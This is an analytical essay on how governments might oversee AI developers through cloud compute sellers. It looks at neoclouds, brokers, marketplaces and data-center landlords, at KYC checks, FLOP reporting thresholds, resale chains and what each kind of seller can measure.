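# Neoclouds, GPU brokers and other small compute sellers in the oversight of AI through the cloud

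## Smaller compute sellers and what oversight through the cloud asks of them

Developers of advanced AI models need thousands of specialized chips, and many rent them instead of buying them. Several AI governance proposals would therefore have governments oversee developers through the companies that rent out the chips. These providers would check who their customers are, record how much computing power ("compute") each one uses, and cut off service when the law requires it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed this idea at length in *Governing Through the Cloud*, mostly with very large cloud companies in mind.

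Many other sellers have since entered the market. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs, the graphics processors used for most AI work. These companies range from firms with dozens of data centers to newcomers with very little capacity. The market also includes brokers that own no chips. Whether oversight can work through these sellers depends on what each one knows about its customers, what it can physically do, and which laws apply to it.

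### Who sells computing power

| Kind of seller | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Runs a very large general cloud, of which AI chips are one part | Amazon Web Services |
| Neocloud | Rents out AI chips as its main business | CoreWeave |
| Reseller or broker | Sells or arranges access to capacity that another company owns or operates | Ingram Micro, a distributor that resells cloud services |
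| GPU marketplace | Matches many chip owners with renters, often by the hour | Vast.ai |
| Data-center landlord | Leases out buildings, power and cooling, and does not run the computers inside | Digital Realty |

"Smaller" here means smaller than a hyperscaler, and sellers in this group vary widely in size. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* reports that CoreWeave draws more than 850 megawatts across 43 data centers and serves nine of the ten leading model providers. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) counted CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda as the giants of the sector. It also listed a couple of dozen "emerging" neoclouds, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not yet installed any. Concerns about sellers at one end of this range may not apply to those at the other.

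Brokers and marketplaces usually don't own GPUs, and they differ mainly in how much people are involved in a sale. Patel and Nishball liken a broker to a real estate agent, who talks to both sides and takes a cut of the deal. A marketplace works more like Amazon's online store, where the buyer picks from a list of offers.

One company can also have several of these roles. According to Patel and Nishball, Microsoft, a hyperscaler, was spending about $200 million a month on neocloud GPUs in 2024. If a hyperscaler rents such GPUs to its own customers, the neocloud that operates them may never learn the identity of the end user, the person or company running the work.

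### What the customer rents, and what the seller asks first

Most of the proposals concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage and networking. The standard definition comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this definition, the customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software", including its own operating system, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure.

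Customers can also rent chips through a managed platform, where the provider looks after the operating system and the customer brings only its application. This difference can decide whether a law applies. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* is a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on a bill in Congress to extend export controls to rented chips. It warns that a law limited to IaaS would miss a customer who trained the same model on a managed platform.

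An IaaS provider can run its own software, called a hypervisor, on each machine to divide it up, isolate customers from one another and manage the machine. Or it can hand over the whole physical machine with none of its own software between the customer and the hardware, which is known as bare metal. Patel and Nishball note that neoclouds often do this. A bare-metal provider loses its view from inside the machine, but Heim and colleagues point out that it still controls the network.

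The other basic tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies who a customer is, who owns it and, in stricter versions, what it will use the service for. KYC comes from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers, examine risky ones more closely, find the people who ultimately own or control a client company, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

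Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, sketched what such a scheme might collect. A provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the identity of every "beneficial owner", which in US rules means anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check these answers against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. "Where relevant", it would also look into anyone to whom the customer sublet the capacity. This last check is a minor item on their list, but it may well be the hardest to carry out in a market full of intermediaries.

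### The provider as go-between

Governments already use private companies to apply rules to other people. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse to board some. They propose that compute providers do four comparable jobs for the most capable AI systems.

The provider would act as a *securer*, guarding the building, updating the hardware's built-in software, keeping customers' machines separate and running the firewalls. Much of this work is meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. The customer also has to control its own staff and accounts. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

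As a *record keeper*, the provider would keep information that it mostly has already, since it needs to know which machines a customer used and for how long in order to send a bill. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use these records to trace an AI system back to the company that built it. Heim and colleagues expected that in many cases the data would stay with the provider until a warrant or some other legal authority required the provider to hand it over.

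Acting as a *verifier* takes more effort. The provider would confirm the customer's identity and compare what the customer says it is doing with data from the machines. For example, if a developer claimed to be training several small models, each below a reporting threshold, but was really training one large model, the provider could notice the mismatch and flag it. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could likely recognize large training runs and estimate the number of operations from data such as chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. Checking details such as which data went into the training would require inspecting the customer's code or data, which providers by design do not normally do.

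Finally, the provider could be an *enforcer*. Because it controls the machines, it can refuse to start a large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government, slow down a suspicious job, or close the account, which providers already do. In 2024, providers could not switch off one particular model and leave the customer's other work running, again because they would have to see the code or data.

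Oversight through the cloud doesn't work if the provider itself cheats, so Heim and colleagues also wanted oversight of providers through spot checks and possibly licenses and a registry of advanced chips. They were most worried about providers with close financial ties to a lab, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. When the provider and the lab both profit from faster progress, both have a motive to report falsely.

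### A checkpoint at a threshold

Egan and Heim had published a more specific plan a few months earlier. The US government would set a threshold in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only customers near or above the threshold would face the full check. Because providers bill by the chip-hour, they could estimate the number of operations from an invoice without reading any of the customer's data.

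A customer's total compute use builds up over time, and nobody can be sure in advance who will reach the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore suggested warning customers at, say, 50 and 80 percent of it. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because an order for thousands of GPUs normally goes through a sales team, and because most customers either use far less than the threshold or clearly intend to exceed it.

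Providers would record which customers they supplied or refused above the threshold. They would also report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile might cover companies that were on the Entity List (the US trade blacklist), had no clear source of funding, or asked for much more computing than the leading models of the time required.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would write the rules with industry, revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient, and impose penalties. The United States would also press other countries to adopt matching schemes, because customers could otherwise avoid the questions by buying compute in a country where sellers didn't have to ask them.

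### An industry of a few large companies

Both papers assumed that the providers that mattered would be few and mostly rich. Egan and Heim expected their plan to affect only "a small number of US compute providers". They thought companies such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle had the means to comply, and they relied on a high threshold to keep the burden off everyone else. Heim and colleagues described an industry consolidated by economies of scale, with far fewer capable providers than there are banks.

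The argument that evasion would be difficult relies on this assumption. Some bank customers break a large cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report, which is called structuring. An AI developer could try the same with a training run. Heim and colleagues considered a threshold, *T*, set just above the largest existing models. A markedly better model usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last generation, so it would need roughly 10*T*. To stay below *T* at every provider, the developer would have to split the run across more than ten of them, each with very large capacity. They thought it would be hard to find that many, and harder to do so unnoticed.

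With 209 sellers on a list, ten no longer sounds like many. But the number of sellers matters less here than the number with enough chips. The chips needed for a training run are

*N* = *C* / (*P* × *u* × *t*),

where *C* is the total number of operations, *P* the peak speed of one chip, *u* the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and *t* the running time. Take *C* = 10<sup>26</sup>, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues put the requirement at around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. With a peak of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about right for an H100 at the precision common in training, the formula gives something nearer 38,000.

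Either figure is far above what most neoclouds were installing at the time. Patel and Nishball reported that most new neocloud clusters had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, and on the same assumptions a cluster of 2,048 H100s would take about four and a half years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Newer chips shorten that considerably, and some of the largest neoclouds were planning for hundreds of thousands of them. So a handful of neoclouds can now host a very large run, while the many smaller ones matter for such runs only if somebody can combine many small clusters.

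Combining them is awkward, because training works best on chips with fast connections to one another. A developer could instead train in stages and carry the partly trained model from one provider to the next. Heim and colleagues proposed watching the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer whose cluster could reach the threshold within months stands out by the size of its order, even if it leaves early. Neither measure catches a customer who places many modest orders under different names. To detect that, providers would have to share information. Both papers proposed ways to do so without exposing customers' business, though Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law might be an obstacle. Such sharing is presumably easier to arrange among five companies than among two hundred.

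Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and read the privacy policies of CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Lambda alongside those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They treated basic customer and usage data as something that providers in general already collect. Their main concern about smaller companies was that new duties might keep these companies out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers, so they wanted verification tools that a small provider could afford. They hardly discuss the possibility that oversight might fail at the small providers.

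Heim and colleagues make a second simplification, which may matter more than the head count, by focusing on companies that own and operate data centers. Such a provider controls the premises, runs the machines and deals with the customer, so it can do all four jobs. In a chain of smaller sellers, a landlord may have the building, a neocloud the machines and a broker the contract with the end user. The broker might then know the end user's name but see nothing of the workload, which is visible to a neocloud that knows only the broker.

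### Four aims

What counts as a failure also depends on what the oversight is for, and people want it for at least four different reasons.

**Denying chips to restricted users.** US export controls bar certain foreign buyers, above all Chinese ones, from buying the best AI chips, but a barred buyer may try to rent them instead. To prevent this, the seller must know who the end user is, and even fairly small deals can matter. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips through a data center in Indonesia. Tan estimates that this is enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. A threshold high enough to exempt small sellers would probably let a customer of this size through. Any middleman between the machines and the user is a serious problem, because shell companies can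 hide the real owner and virtual private networks can hide the real location.

When a known lab trains a large model, the government wants to know how much computing went into it and when. A neocloud that builds a cluster for one lab knows the number of chips, how they connect and how long they have been running, so it could be an excellent source of this information even if its checks on walk-in customers were poor. It might also depend on that lab for most of its income, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. A hyperscaler that has invested in the lab has a similar reason.

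KYC does little to protect model weights, because a thief can break into a data center's systems without becoming a customer. Protection depends on locks, guards, up-to-date software and proper separation between customers. Even a landlord that knows nothing about the computing in its building matters, because it may well control who can enter.

**To stop a workload**, a seller needs control over the machines, the network or the power, and somebody on duty who will act on a valid order. A neocloud can cut off a bare-metal customer's network access without seeing its code. A broker with no machines must ask the operator to stop the workload. A landlord could in principle cut the power, though that would shut down everything else on the same circuits.

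A broker that hides its clients' names therefore weakens export controls but may have no effect on the theft of weights. A neocloud with careless security makes that theft easier, but it may not matter for export controls if its only customer is famous.

### The weak-link claim and its rival

Tan reports that Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor of RASA, used the phrase more broadly, calling cloud rentals in general the "weakest link" in US export controls. The narrower claim about smaller sellers is that, within the cloud, oversight is more likely to fail at a neocloud, a broker or a marketplace than at a hyperscaler. This claim can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

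They may mean that smaller sellers *know less* about end users, since each resale puts another company between the machines and the person using them. That problem would apply equally to a hyperscaler that sells through resellers, and hardly at all to a neocloud that deals directly with its customers. They may mean that smaller sellers have *less capacity to check*, because they lack compliance staff, security engineers or the money to turn away a doubtful customer. Or they may mean that smaller sellers *fall outside the rules*, because a law names only large companies, covers only IaaS, or applies only to companies in one country. A seller with better staff could still fall outside the law, and extending the law to a broker would not by itself let it see the workload.

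The rival view is that providers of any size would do about equally well or badly under the same rule. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security gave this view some support in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The fellow wrote that US cloud providers of every size had "no binding obligation" to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government. (In November 2026 BIS, the US export-control agency, issued a rule that covers some rentals to Chinese companies.) In the fellow's example, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, gained access to restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services, a hyperscaler. This came to light only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. The case shows that a large provider's resources don't guarantee it will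 prevent such access, but it can't show how often this happens at large providers compared with small ones.

The history of banking supports the same conclusion. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Banks had the staff and records to comply but lacked a reason to use them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

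A small seller may have an advantage over a hyperscaler in knowing its customers. A neocloud that rents out whole clusters on long contracts negotiates with each buyer, whereas a hyperscaler also serves many customers who sign up online with a credit card. Marketplaces have less of this advantage because a renter may never deal with a person.

Enforcing the same rule on every seller would help distinguish the two views. If the rival view is right, neoclouds and brokers should soon perform about as well as hyperscalers, but a gap should remain if the weak-link claim is right about knowledge or capacity. Cost could plausibly cause such a gap because part of the expense of a KYC program does not shrink with company size. One compliance lawyer's salary is trivial for Amazon but a real expense for a seller with a single cluster.

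## Who supplies the chips: the market and its layers of resale

If oversight is more likely to fail at smaller sellers, the damage depends partly on how many chips they have. Nobody publishes an exact figure. The nearest substitute is an estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, which the research organization Epoch AI bases on vendors' sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, even though new neoclouds were opening during that period.

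The other 29 percent is a loose upper bound on the neoclouds' share because it also includes Chinese companies, Elon Musk's xAI, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group after the hyperscalers, but does not estimate their share.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to the rental market, which customer checks would cover. Meta had no cloud division in early 2026, and Google and Microsoft keep many chips for their own products and research. A neocloud rents out nearly all its chips, so neoclouds should have a larger share of rentals than of chips. The size of the difference is unclear because hyperscalers don't disclose how they divide their chips between customers and themselves.

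### Megawatts, chips and dollars

Neoclouds usually describe their size in electrical power. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 850 megawatts running at the end of 2025. Its *2Q26 Results* (2026) reported more than 1,500 megawatts across 51 data centers. By the end of September 2026 the company had passed 1,700, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

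OpenAI's figures offer a rough way to convert this power into chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the researchers estimated that the 1,900 megawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 supplied as much computing power as 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, or about 916 per megawatt. At the same rate, CoreWeave would have had

850 × 916 ≈ 780,000 H100-equivalents.

That is about 6 percent of the more than 13 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had sold by then. It would be a smaller share of all AI chips, since Google and Amazon also design their own. The calculation assumes that CoreWeave had a similar mix of chips to OpenAI and that all 850 megawatts powered computing equipment. If some went to cooling and other overhead, CoreWeave's total would be lower, perhaps between 460,000 and 710,000 H100-equivalents, based on the range of overheads Epoch AI considered for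 OpenAI.

Power figures also don't reflect the age of the chips. According to Epoch AI's numbers, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match about 1,210 H100s. A neocloud that replaced its H100s with GB200s could therefore increase its computing power by about 75% without using more electricity.

Contracted power is even less useful as a measure of what a seller can supply today. CoreWeave had more than 4,600 megawatts under contract in September 2026, but over 60 percent of that was not yet running. More than 1,300 of those megawatts were outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave did not disclose how much of this foreign capacity was running, which a regulator would want to know.

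The neocloud sector's revenue was more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the last quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). By the middle of 2026, the sector's revenue was about $12 billion a quarter, according to *Neoclouds*, a profile of six providers by the industry newsletter Measured AI.

Estimating the sector's chips from these totals probably gives too high a number. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* put the company's annual revenue at more than $5 billion, about a fifth of Synergy's total. If every neocloud earned as much per chip as CoreWeave, the sector would have had nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, or about 30 percent of everything Nvidia had sold. But Nvidia's four or five largest customers alone accounted for about half of its data-center revenue, as Epoch AI notes, and neoclouds share the other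 half with Chinese firms, government-backed projects and ordinary businesses.

One likely reason for the overestimate is double counting. Synergy's list of neoclouds includes Core Scientific, which is mainly a landlord. When CoreWeave uses part of a customer's payment to pay rent to Core Scientific, adding the two companies' revenue counts that rent twice.

Price changes also make revenue a less reliable measure of how much compute a company supplies. CoreWeave's revenue rose 42 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its active power rose by about 200 megawatts, or roughly 13 percent. Management told investors that prices had gone up by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter.

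Backlog is the value of signed contracts that a company has yet to fulfill. CoreWeave's was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026), and about $132.5 billion nine months later. Backlog shows how fast buyers are committing, but much of it is for machines that are not yet running.

By these figures, neoclouds together probably owned more than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but well under 29 percent. A scheme that covered only the biggest companies would reach most of the chips, but the remainder is large in absolute terms. CoreWeave alone probably had several times the 60,000 H100s that Heim and colleagues thought a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need.

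### From the building to the user

The table shows the usual chain of companies between a building full of chips and the person who uses them.

| Layer | Owns the chips? | What access it controls | Signs with | Knows the end user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center landlord | Rarely | Doors and power, but no passwords | A neocloud or hyperscaler | Only if the tenant tells it or the deal is public |
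| Neocloud | Usually, often with borrowed money | The machines, until it hands a customer administrator access | The landlord below; a hyperscaler, reseller or final customer above | Yes, if it deals with the user directly |
| Hyperscaler or reseller renting from a neocloud | No | Its own customers' accounts, if it runs a cloud service on the machines | The neocloud below; its own customers above | It knows its direct customer, who may have sublet |
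| Final customer | No | Its own accounts and software | Whichever company sold it the capacity | It is the end user, unless it has sublet |

Many of the landlords used to mine bitcoin, which requires cheap land and a large connection to the power grid, as AI data centers do. Core Scientific, a former miner, has $10.2 billion in contracts with CoreWeave over 12 years, Bajarin reports, and Cipher Digital has two leases worth $9.3 billion. Some miners have become neoclouds themselves. Network World's *Neoclouds gain momentum in a supply-constrained world* (2026) puts IREN and TeraWulf in this group. IREN has a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft from its own sites, so it can be both the landlord and the neocloud.

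CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the neocloud's securities filing for the first quarter, lists $36.4 billion of property and equipment and about $10 billion of operating lease liabilities. These figures fit a company that buys its machines and rents most of its space. Other neoclouds own less. Measured AI describes one that operates entirely in rented buildings, with a hyperscaler guaranteeing the rent.

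Lenders also have a financial interest in the chips. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt by September 2026, and Epoch AI notes that a cluster may be collateral for a loan or belong partly to outside investors. A bank could acquire a claim on thousands of chips without asking who uses them.

The company that owns the chips may not be the one that issues logins to their users. When a neocloud rents a whole cluster to a hyperscaler as bare metal, the hyperscaler can install its own cloud software and create accounts for its own customers. The neocloud's technicians do not issue these logins, so they have no list of the people who use them.

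### Hyperscalers and Nvidia as tenants

Microsoft has been the most prominent hyperscaler renting from neoclouds. Besides its contracts with CoreWeave and IREN, it agreed in September 2025 to pay Nebius $17.4 billion through 2031 for capacity in New Jersey. Meta has signed similar deals, including one with Nebius worth up to $27 billion. Its initial commitment to CoreWeave is for up to $14.2 billion through 2031, according to CoreWeave's annual filing (quoted in *Primary documents*).

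These deals look alike on a neocloud's books but affect oversight differently. Meta uses the chips itself, so a neocloud that rents to Meta knows the end user. Microsoft may do the same, but Epoch AI notes that Microsoft also resells some of the neocloud capacity it rents, and in those cases only Microsoft knows the end user.

This arrangement weakens one version of the weak-link claim. Someone who rents a CoreWeave chip through Microsoft has to pass Microsoft's checks, however good CoreWeave's own are. The share of users who face only a neocloud's checks is therefore smaller than the neoclouds' share of chips suggests. But an order to cut off a particular customer would have to go to Microsoft, or pass from CoreWeave to Microsoft and back.

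It is hard to tell how long hyperscalers will keep renting, because explanations of why they rent differ. Bajarin says that they rent mainly because their own data centers cannot meet demand, and that they take capacity wherever they find it while also trying to secure more directly. The investment newsletter I/O Fund describes a more skeptical explanation, that hyperscalers rent to move spending from their capital budgets to their operating costs. If the shortage is the main reason, this layer of the chain could shrink once hyperscalers finish building their own data centers, but it could last much longer if the reason is accounting.

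Nvidia also rents chips from neoclouds. The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to lease about 18,000 of its own chips from Lambda for $1.5 billion. The deal made Nvidia a major customer of a company that it sells chips to and has invested in. Who uses the chips matters for oversight. Lambda knows the end user if Nvidia's own researchers use them, but it would know only Nvidia if Nvidia rented them out again, as it has done with other providers' capacity through its DGX Cloud service.

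### A chain from CoreWeave to OpenAI

Reuters reported in June 2025 that CoreWeave would supply computing capacity on Nvidia chips to Google's cloud division, which would sell that capacity to OpenAI. The report cited people familiar with the deal.

CoreWeave owns the chips here, and its contract and invoices are with Google. Google knows that its customer is OpenAI, but the paperwork between CoreWeave and Google need not record this, so CoreWeave could have been unaware that OpenAI was the end user.

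In practice it didn't, because the deal was large, journalists wrote about it, and OpenAI was already buying from CoreWeave directly. CoreWeave's filing (see *Primary documents*) describes a May 2025 contract under which OpenAI committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. Even Nvidia, which made the chips, could see a customer this large further down the chain. It wrote in its annual filing that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

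A smaller user would be less visible. Suppose Google rented 200 of the same chips to a little-known start-up. CoreWeave would invoice Google in the same way, no newspaper would report the deal, and CoreWeave would have no reason to learn the start-up's name. The Shanghai start-up that Tan describes, with its 2,300 chips, was closer to this size than to OpenAI's.

The two routes make it hard to add up even a well-known user's computing. If a government asked CoreWeave how many of its chips OpenAI was using, CoreWeave could count those under its direct contract, but it would need Google to say which of the machines Google rents were serving OpenAI. If the government then asked Google the same question, Google would count those machines too, and the government might add them twice. To avoid this, both companies' reports would need to identify the machines in the same way, such as by cluster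 name or serial number.

OpenAI also rents from Microsoft and Oracle, so the government would need their records too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, now rents some of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google. A list of compute sellers that included only cloud companies would omit SpaceX.

### Reselling unused reserved capacity

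Customers can add another layer by passing on reserved capacity they don't need. Long contracts give them a reason to do so, because such contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the reserved hours even if it leaves the chips idle. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article for the investment newsletter Second Order, reports that 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from customer commitments.

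For example, suppose a start-up signed a two-year contract in 2023 for 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour, roughly the market price that Epoch AI gives for that year. If it turned out to need only 750, the other 250 would cost it

250 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $6.6 million a year

for nothing. By 2024 the market price had fallen to a little over $2 an hour. Subletting the idle chips at $2.20 would bring back about $4.8 million, so even a sublease at a loss would be much better than no sublease.

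Rising prices give customers a reason to sublet their chips. CoreWeave's management said in late 2026 that its older chips were selling for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. A customer with a cheap contract from before the increase could sublet at a profit, even if it had some use for the chips itself.

The form of contract a broker uses for such a deal determines who learns the new user's name. The broker may introduce the two parties and take a commission. If the operator then agrees to transfer the contract, the new user signs with the operator, which can run its usual checks. If the original customer instead keeps the contract and gives the new user a login, the operator sees the same account as before, paid for by the same company. If the broker buys the unused hours and sells them in its own name, the original customer may not learn who the new user is either.

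A marketplace platform connects buyers and sellers and usually has at least an account for each. Amazon runs such a marketplace for its own cloud, where a customer can sell the remainder of certain reservations to another customer. Amazon operates the machines and keeps a record of both customers. On an independent marketplace, the machines' operator has the same information only if the marketplace passes on the buyer's details, which it may not have checked thoroughly.

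Standard cloud terms often forbid informal subletting. Google Cloud's terms, for instance, do not let ordinary customers resell or sublicense the service, and Google makes separate agreements with approved resellers. Contracts for whole clusters are usually negotiated privately, so outsiders seldom know what they allow. An operator could permit subletting only if it approves each new user. It could also add a flow-down clause, which obliges the buyer to impose its own duties, such as verifying users, on anyone it resells to.

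A ban on resale leaves a large gap, though, because cloud customers are generally allowed to build products for other people on the machines they rent. A company can rent 500 chips and run a website where its own customers train models. Whether this service counts as "reselling" the chips depends on the wording of the contract. The cloud operator has only one customer in its records, even though hundreds of people may be using the machines.

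An operator also doesn't have much commercial reason to look for violations, because it gets paid under a take-or-pay contract no matter who uses the chips. It has somewhat more reason when prices rise, because customers who sublet hours they bought at lower prices then compete with its own sales. But the operator would be protecting its prices, and it could settle the matter by charging a higher fee without asking for the new user's name.

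### A few customers pay most of the bills

At the other extreme, some neoclouds know who their main customer is and depend on it heavily. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and one other company for 15 percent.

Revenue is less concentrated in the latest figures. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 30 percent of revenue and its second largest for 24 percent. A year earlier, a single customer had accounted for 67 percent. CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letters and warns that a letter may refer to different customers in different periods, so Sean cautions against assuming that the customer at 67 percent is the one now at 24 percent. Nebius's largest customer similarly accounted for 33 percent of its revenue.

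Suppose a law required CoreWeave to report its main customer's largest training runs and anything suspicious about them. If a customer that supplied 30 percent of the quarter's revenue, about $1.1 billion, took its business elsewhere, CoreWeave might be unable to pay its lenders. Its interest bill for the same quarter was $846 million.

Customers have also become a source of finance. Payments CoreWeave had received for services it had yet to deliver grew by $2.1 billion during the quarter, and the company expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Global Data Center Hub calls this probably the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise. A seller financed this way would have good reason to give a large customer the benefit of the doubt.

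However, the customer can't easily leave, because a take-or-pay contract binds it for years and, while chips are scarce, it would struggle to find another cluster of the same size. Its main threat is to let the contract lapse or place its next order with a competitor. That threat would be much weaker if every provider had to file the same report, because switching wouldn't let the customer avoid the report.

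This conflict of interest matters more for some kinds of report than for others. A seller needs little judgment to report a routine count of chips and hours, and the government can compare that count with electricity use or with the customer's own figures. Sellers would be most tempted to stay silent about a suspicion, because they have to decide that something looks wrong and may have to defend that decision to their most important customer.

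Concentration also helps oversight. In 2024, a regulator that wanted to know what most of CoreWeave's machines were used for could have started with one customer, Microsoft. But Microsoft might have been using the chips for its own products or renting them to others, so a rule that required only the main customer's name might not have identified the end user.

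## What each kind of seller can see and count

How much a seller can learn about its customers depends more on what it rents out than on its size. Amazon learns little about what happens inside a machine it rents out as bare metal, while a small neocloud that runs a cluster for a customer can learn a great deal. The table compares what the seller could record in five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Billing data | Chips and hours | Power draw | Network traffic | Contents (code, data, model) |
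|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed cluster | Account, chip type, time | Exact, for each job | Each chip | Volume and destinations, inside and outside the cluster | Technically within reach, but contracts normally forbid looking |
| Virtual machine | Account, chip type, time | Exact, for each machine | Each server, sometimes each chip | Volume and destinations | Normally closed to the seller |
| Bare metal | Account, servers, contract period | Exact, for the whole order | Each server or rack | Volume and destinations, if the seller runs the switches | Closed to the seller |
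| Whole building | Tenant, rent, electricity | Only an estimate from power | The building or a hall | Usually nothing | Closed to the landlord |
| Marketplace listing | Renter's account, held by the platform | Exact, for each listing | Known to the machine's owner | Known mostly to the owner | Sometimes within the owner's reach |

In a managed cluster, the seller runs the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Its logs show when a job started, how many chips it used and which account submitted it. If a regulator asks whether a customer ran a single job on 20,000 chips in March, this seller can look up the answer. A seller of virtual machines knows which machines the customer had and for how long, but not when each job on them started or ended.

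A bare-metal seller can still read the power draw, because a server normally has a small separate computer for maintenance that works without the customer's operating system. The seller can also get information from the network switches. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so machines with no connection between them are very unlikely to be working on the same run. Heim and colleagues point out that the cluster's wiring plan also helps, because it shows how many machines could work together.

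A customer can give a false name, address or payment details, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the seller's record of chips and hours. A regulator can therefore trust a seller's count of machines more than its account of who rented them.

A data center landlord has to estimate a tenant's computing capacity from its electricity use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino et al., 2026) cites tests in which a server with H100 chips drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, although its maker rated it at 10.2. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so 32,500 chips would draw about 34 megawatts before cooling and other overhead. The landlord also needs to know which chips the tenant installed, because by Epoch AI's figures, a building that draws 50 megawatts could hold about 34,500 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of 60,500 H100s.

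On a marketplace, a regulator would need both the platform's account records and the machine owner's readings to connect a person with a workload.

### From an invoice to a number of operations

Several proposed rules set their thresholds in FLOP, which no seller puts on an invoice. The formula for the number of chips in a training run also works in reverse:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds.

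An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization, one chip running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) performs

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.08 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, or 70 million chip-hours. A marketplace machine with eight H100s would do about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in that time, roughly 1/4,000 of the total.

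The seller knows the number of chips and the hours from its invoices and the peak speed from the maker's data sheet, so the main unknown is utilization. If utilization were between 30 and 50 percent, the same 32,500 chips would have done between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The number format adds uncertainty. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so a seller that assumed 16-bit training could underestimate the total by up to half.

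Heim and colleagues call an estimate from invoices "theoretical" and one from measurements of the chips "empirical". The empirical estimate is better but requires readings such as how busy each chip's cores were, which a bare-metal seller may not have. Neither estimate isolates a training run, because a customer might split its chips among one large run, dozens of experiments and a public chatbot. The total is therefore only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. That limit is often enough to show that a customer did not train a very large model on the seller's chips. For example, if the chips could have done at most 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the customer can't have used them to train a model that took 10<sup>26</sup>.

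US export rules avoid the problem of utilization by rating chips in total processing performance (TPP), which measures the hardware's capability rather than how a customer used it.

### Adding up five sellers

Suppose a developer rents the 32,500 chips from five sellers, with 6,500 from each. Each seller records about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the law requires each seller to report customers that reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, all five can comply without filing a report.

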